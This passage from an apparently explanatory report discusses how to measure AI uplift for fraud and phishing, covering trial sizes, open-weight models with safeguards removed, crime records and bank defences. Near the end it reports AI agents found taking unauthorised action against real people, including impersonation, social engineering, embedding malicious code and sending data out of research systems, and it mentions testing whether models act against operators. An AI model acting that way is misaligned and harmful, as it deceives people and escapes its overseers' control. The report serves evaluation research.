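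To measure how much labour AI saves, researchers could pay people to do a harmless version of a scam worker's job, such as chatting with volunteers in a language the workers don't speak, and count how many conversations each worker manages with and without AI. In the RAND trial on hacking, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and people with technical experience 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finish can also mislead, because AI may help slower people finish who otherwise wouldn't.

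### Trials with people of different skill

Since AI may help beginners and experts by different amounts, a trial should include both. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contribute anything. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, said that participants often used AI less than expected. Most of them thought that a trial meant to find the most a model can do should use participants who already know how to use such tools or who receive training.

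For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind. The interviewees described several practical problems. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they rely on students or professionals. People in the group without AI may secretly use it. A company may also change its model during the trial, and one interviewee had seen a model start to refuse requests it had previously accepted.

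Another interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline improves so gradually that nobody notices how far AI has come. If each new model makes people 20% more effective than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but after ten models people are about six times as effective as at the start. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI's framework uses.

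Many trials are also too small. Suppose researchers want to compare two click rates, p₁ and p₂. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (5% significance). Each group then needs about this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Click rates to tell apart | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
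| 4% and 10% | 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0900) / 0.06² | 280 |
| 54% and 56% | 7.85 × (0.2484 + 0.2464) / 0.02² | 9,700 |

The rates in the top row are close to those for generic and AI-written spear phishing in the German trial, which had far more than 280 people in each group. The bottom row uses the rates Heiding and colleagues found for AI emails without and with human correction. The gap there is a third as large as in the top row, which multiplies the number of people needed by nine. Click rates near 50% also vary more by chance, which multiplies that number by almost four again.

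Heiding's groups of about 25 people were large enough to distinguish AI emails from ordinary spam. But another kind of email would have needed a click rate of about 88% for the trial to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the AI emails. The trial could therefore show only that the difference between AI and human experts wasn't enormous, not that they were equal.

A trial with 19,400 people would rarely be worthwhile, because a two-point difference hardly matters to an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. If both kinds of email had a true click rate of 54%, a test with about 425 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing that the rates were within ten points.

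The trials that Paskov's interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial can reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reaches about 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would raise the 280 in the table to about 460. They also list nine published evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four don't state how many people took part, and one had only eight people per group. Eight of the nine were about biological, chemical or similar weapons, one was about hacking, and none was about fraud.

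*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of aiming for statistical power. Small studies can do this well. Watching 20 people might reveal that novices believe any answer the model gives, which a click rate would not show. But a bank can't use a description to estimate how many more of its customers will lose money, and "no significant difference" in a study of 20 people is not evidence that a model is safe.

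Running a new trial for every model would also be too slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on ordinary automated tests, and running trials with people only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set limit. Someone would first have to run enough trials to learn which scores predict uplift, and very few trials exist for fraud.

### Open-weight models without safeguards

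A test of a chatbot with its safeguards in place shows what a casual user can get from it today, but not what a criminal can get from a downloaded model after removing the safeguards. Mai and colleagues included two such models, though ideally evaluators would test each model both with and without its safeguards, so that they don't mistake refusals for a lack of capability.

The comparison would also show how much harm a company's safeguards prevent. If an unguarded open-weight model helps a fraudster as much as a closed model would without its safeguards, then stricter safeguards on the closed model will protect few people.

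These tests are fairly cheap to run, and a downloaded copy of a model never changes in the middle of a trial. The main drawback is the security risk, because the questions and answers could help real criminals. The UK institute gives its prompts and detailed grading rules only to researchers whose identity it has verified.

### Records of real crime

None of these tests counts victims. A bank can see that a customer sent money to a stranger, and an AI company may be able to see that somebody drafted the scam messages, but neither sees the whole crime. The UK AI Security Institute points out that fraudsters hide what they do, and that reports often omit which models the fraudsters used and how well existing defences worked.

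Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and security teams to build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity online. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency. According to Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*, the taskforce would collect data from police across the country on how criminal groups use AI.

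Records like these could show which models criminals choose, how many workers they still employ, how much they earn, and whether the experiments are measuring the right things. But the records arrive late and cover mostly the criminals who get caught. Sharing them also raises privacy problems, since they would include victims' messages and bank details. If a criminal ran an open-weight model at home, the police would have to find it on a seized computer.

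### Testing the defences

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that as more people gain access to powerful models, society can't rely only on controlling the models. It also has to adapt, which they define as reducing the harm from a given ability once it has spread. They distinguish three ways to do this and apply them to spear phishing:

- Avoidance makes an attack harder or more costly to attempt. For example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find.
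- Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, a company can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, a company can keep false documents among the real ones to mislead a thief.

The same scheme covers measures against fraud. Strict checks on new bank accounts are avoidance, because they make it harder to recruit money mules. Passkeys are a defence against stolen passwords. A payment delay is a remedy, since it gives a deceived customer time to change her mind. All three work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, so researchers can measure their effect without knowing which model the criminals used.

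Suppose a bank handles a million payments to new recipients each year, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, with an average loss of $20,000. If a one-day delay led 300 of the victims to cancel, it would save $6 million, or $6 for every payment delayed. The bank could then decide whether that saving justifies delaying the other 999,000 legitimate payments.

The bank could test whether a delay has this effect by applying it to a random half of the payments. By the formula above, detecting a fall in fraud from 0.1% to 0.07% of payments requires about 148,000 payments in each group. No university could arrange a trial that large, but this bank would have enough payments in less than four months. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested something similar for AI products. Companies often introduce them in stages anyway, so researchers can compare the people who already have a product with those still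 waiting for it.

Such evidence is badly needed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that efforts to make society more resilient to AI were uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work. Criminals will also adapt. For example, if a bank delays payments by a day, a scammer who has spent two months befriending a widow can tell her to expect the delay, and the extra day may not change her mind.

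Society may also adapt too slowly. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short to prevent serious attacks, especially if several new threats arrive at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is about open-weight models, argues that preparing society should reinforce AI governance, not replace it.

### Why evaluators might leave fraud to others

Few people can do this work. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, and towards the end their interviewees often recommended people already on the list. A specialist who spends six months on phishing can't use that time to test whether a model would deceive its operators.

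Banks, police and others also guard against fraud, but tests for autonomous and catastrophic harm have no substitute. Adaptation may not help with those harms either. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that hacking tests now need defenders who notice an attack and fight back, which makes the tests much more complex and expensive. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, the institute's security team discovered this during a routine hacking test, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's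 research systems. Banks and police were not in a position to notice that data leaving.

This is a good argument for keeping the scarcest specialists on autonomy, but not for neglecting fraud. A phishing trial mainly needs a cooperative employer and social scientists who would not otherwise be studying how to control AI agents. Measuring how well models deceive strangers is also useful for studying both fraud and autonomy, since the institute's agents impersonated people and tried to manipulate them.

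### Dividing the work

The UK's AI Security Institute already has a research agenda that covers criminal misuse and hacking as well as autonomous systems and societal resilience, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the institute describes a team that works specifically on criminal misuse. The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a separate research area in 2026, partly because cases of misuse had risen steeply.

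Vaccaro and colleagues would have developers predict uplift for each new model and run trials on the most serious dangers, while public institutes keep a secure register of everyone's results. Their plan can be extended to fraud by giving each question to those who could act on the answer:

| Question | Who could measure it | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new model make possible a harm that freely available models don't? | The developer and outside evaluators | Whether and how to release the model |
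| Might the model act against its operators? | The developer and outside evaluators | Training, monitoring and use inside the company |
| What is the weakest open-weight model that can do a given part of a scam? | Public institutes and universities | Which defences to prepare, and how soon |
| Which models do criminals use, and for what? | Police, banks, platforms and AI companies together | Which crimes to investigate and which tests to run |
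| Does a payment delay or a safer login reduce losses? | Banks and employers | Whether to keep the measure or extend it |

Under this division, the people who test frontier models could stop checking whether each one can write a phishing email. They would test only the fraud skills that weaker models still lack, such as holding live phone calls, keeping up a false friendship with a victim for weeks without human help, or deceiving people in languages that most models handle badly.

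The question about the weakest model is the most likely to go unanswered. EU law doesn't require developers of small models to test them for fraud, and the companies with the most testing experience have little reason to study a rival's old model. A public institute would have to choose to do this testing and repeat it as small models improve.
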